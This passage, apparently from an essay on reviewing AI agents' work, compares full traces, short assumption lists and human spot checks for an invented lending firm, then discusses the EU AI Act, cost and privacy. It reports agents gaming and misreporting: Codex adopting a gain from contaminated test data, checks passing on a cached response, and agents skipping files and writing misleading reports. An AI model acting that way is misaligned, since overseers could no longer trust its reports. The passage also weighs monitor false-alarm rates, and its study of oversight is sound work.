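Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review routine for Codex and tested it on five research tasks adapted from known problems. In one task, new training examples raised a classifier's score from 86 to 90 out of 120. Without the routine, Codex adopted the change and reported the gain. With the routine, Codex traced the new examples, found that 8 of the 80 were altered copies of the data used for scoring, disclosed this and kept the old version. In another task, four checks of an online service passed because the program reused a stored response and never contacted the service. Codex ran each task only once with the routine and once without it, and the tasks were chosen because something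 was wrong, so the results illustrate the idea but don't measure how well it works.

### Three policies for the lending firm

The firm could use such tools to keep full traces and show them on request, print a short list of assumptions and unresolved items beside each report, or have a person check the output of chosen steps. Nobody appears to have compared these policies using the same reviewers and reports, so the comparison below combines separate findings with some arithmetic.

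| Policy | Errors it can expose | Time per report | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace on request | Anything recorded, including discarded calculations and side effects | Half an hour or more, but only when the manager asks | The report looks fine, so the manager doesn't ask |
| Short list beside the report | Misread requirements, doubts, choices of method, known gaps | A few minutes | The list lacks whatever the agents didn't notice or didn't disclose |
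| Human check at a chosen step | Errors in that step's output, such as the 320 | About three minutes per figure | The error is in another step or outside the sample |

Full traces cover the most classes of error, but a reviewer needs a reason to request one. In the earlier example, the manager flagged 40 of 200 reports, of which 24 were faulty and 16 sound. Suppose they open the trace only for those 40. A log of 7,230 words, like the one Passi and Singh cite, takes about 30 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so reading all 40 would take about 20 hours. This may clear some of the 16 sound reports, but it can't raise the detection rate above 60%, because the manager had no reason to request traces for the other 16 faulty reports.

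Opening a trace doesn't guarantee finding the fault either. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, gave models the raw logs of coding agents and asked which steps had gone wrong. GPT-5 found 21% of the faulty steps, and only 17% of the steps it named were faulty. When a tool first arranged the same logs into a tree that separated steps that only looked from steps that changed something, the figures rose to 51% and 45%, and the model needed about half as much text. A firm that offers traces should therefore offer an index to them too, which human reviewers presumably need even more than models do.

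The short list takes the least time to read, and it can settle questions that a reviewer can't answer from any document. The manager who set the rule could read "We compared present debt with the limit and did not include the new loan" in five seconds and would spot the mistake at once. The list can also reveal selective reporting, if the analysis agent discloses that it tried five definitions of earnings. But agents are unreliable at reporting their own gaps. In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, four-fifths of the runs that skipped files ended in a misleading report.

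A separate monitor could write the list from the trace, but it would raise false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain a choice worth showing. At the rates GLM-5.3 achieved with the graph, the monitor would flag 54 of those runs and 144 of the other 900, so about one alert in four would be useful. At GPT-5.6 Luna's rates with the original record, one in ten would be. Managers who see the same harmless caveats in every report will stop reading them, much as Claude Code's users came to approve 97% of its requests. An empty list has the opposite danger, because it suggests that the run had no problems.

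Of the three policies, only human checks don't depend on the manager or the agents suspecting a problem. Their value depends on which figures the person checks. The extraction table has 30 figures, and if one is wrong, a random sample of five has a 5/30, or 17%, chance of including it. If the person instead checks the two figures used to calculate the ratio, the debt figure is always checked. Checking two figures per report at three minutes each takes 20 hours for 200 reports, the same as reading 40 traces, and it covers the reports that looked fine.

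Random samples are better for learning about the pipeline than for protecting one loan. A checker who samples five figures from each of 200 reports checks 1,000 figures. If 1% of all figures are wrong, the checker should find about ten errors, enough to show that extraction needs work. The firm can sample rejected search hits in the same way, as lawyers sample discarded documents. Choosing early steps to check also makes sense, because the first checkpoint in Singh and Pawar's pipeline caught nearly everything that any checkpoint caught.

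A human check can still repeat the agent's mistake if the person only looks for 320 in the balance sheet. The checker should work out the total debt before seeing the agent's figure, which takes slightly longer. Checking the table won't help if the agents misread the firm's rule, and it holds up the pipeline until the person is free. I expect most firms would do best to have a person check the two decisive figures every time, include a short list with every report, and keep the trace in reserve. However, I based this ranking on an invented firm's numbers, and it could change if faults usually entered during analysis.

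### Rules that require records

Unlike a firm, which can choose its own policy, an outside reader has to accept whatever the producer provides. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require full research logs and the generated code with any paper that an AI system researched autonomously. Most reviewers now see the paper and occasionally the code. AI-generated papers have already passed peer review, including at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025, though with varying amounts of human help.

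They base their case on the audit in which logs and code made a model much better at finding flaws. They also ask journals to audit the material actively, because otherwise the rule would only create an archive. Even with the logs and code, the model raised many false alarms, so editors should investigate a flag before concluding that a paper is flawed. Editors would also need some assurance that the logs are genuine, because a dishonest author could edit them. A log kept by an outside service would be harder to alter.

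The European Union's AI Act (2024) has broader rules, but only for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it.

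These provisions don't guarantee that a final reviewer sees any intermediate work, because neither article gives the reviewer a right to the log behind an output. For most systems, the Act also sets out the logs' purposes, such as identifying risks, without specifying exactly what they must contain. The Norvane report might fall outside the rules, since the Act's entry on creditworthiness covers people, not companies.

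As adopted, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and personal credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A firm planning for these duties should therefore use the dates in the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

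### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Records of intermediate work are cheap to store but take time to read. A journal could audit a random share of submissions or have a model check them first. VeriTrail costs a few dollars per text, which suggests that a first pass by a model is affordable, although people would then have to deal with the model's mistakes. Logs also come in many formats, and Li's team found fixed parsers so brittle that their tool writes a new one when it meets an unfamiliar layout. A rule requiring a common format would avoid this problem, though developers would have to do some work to adopt it.

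Privacy is a harder problem. A trace can contain Norvane's unpublished accounts, employees' messages and passwords that an agent happened to read, none of which belong in a six-page report. The firm can restrict access, delete logs after a fixed period and strip out passwords before storing anything. Redacting more than that can hide errors from reviewers. If the report misstates a confidential letter from Norvane's bank, a reviewer with a blacked-out copy can't find the mistake. Giving one cleared person the full text would work better than giving everyone a redacted copy.

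Developers may also object that traces reveal prompts and methods to competitors. Confidential inspection is a reasonable answer when the inspector is a public authority, and the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets they receive. It works less well for journals, whose reviewers are often rivals in the same field, so a journal might need auditors who don't review papers.

A producer could instead release only the records behind a disputed claim. A reviewer could then see that Norvane's debt figure came from the wrong line of the balance sheet, but couldn't rule out selective reporting, because the producer could release the calculation it published and withhold the other four.
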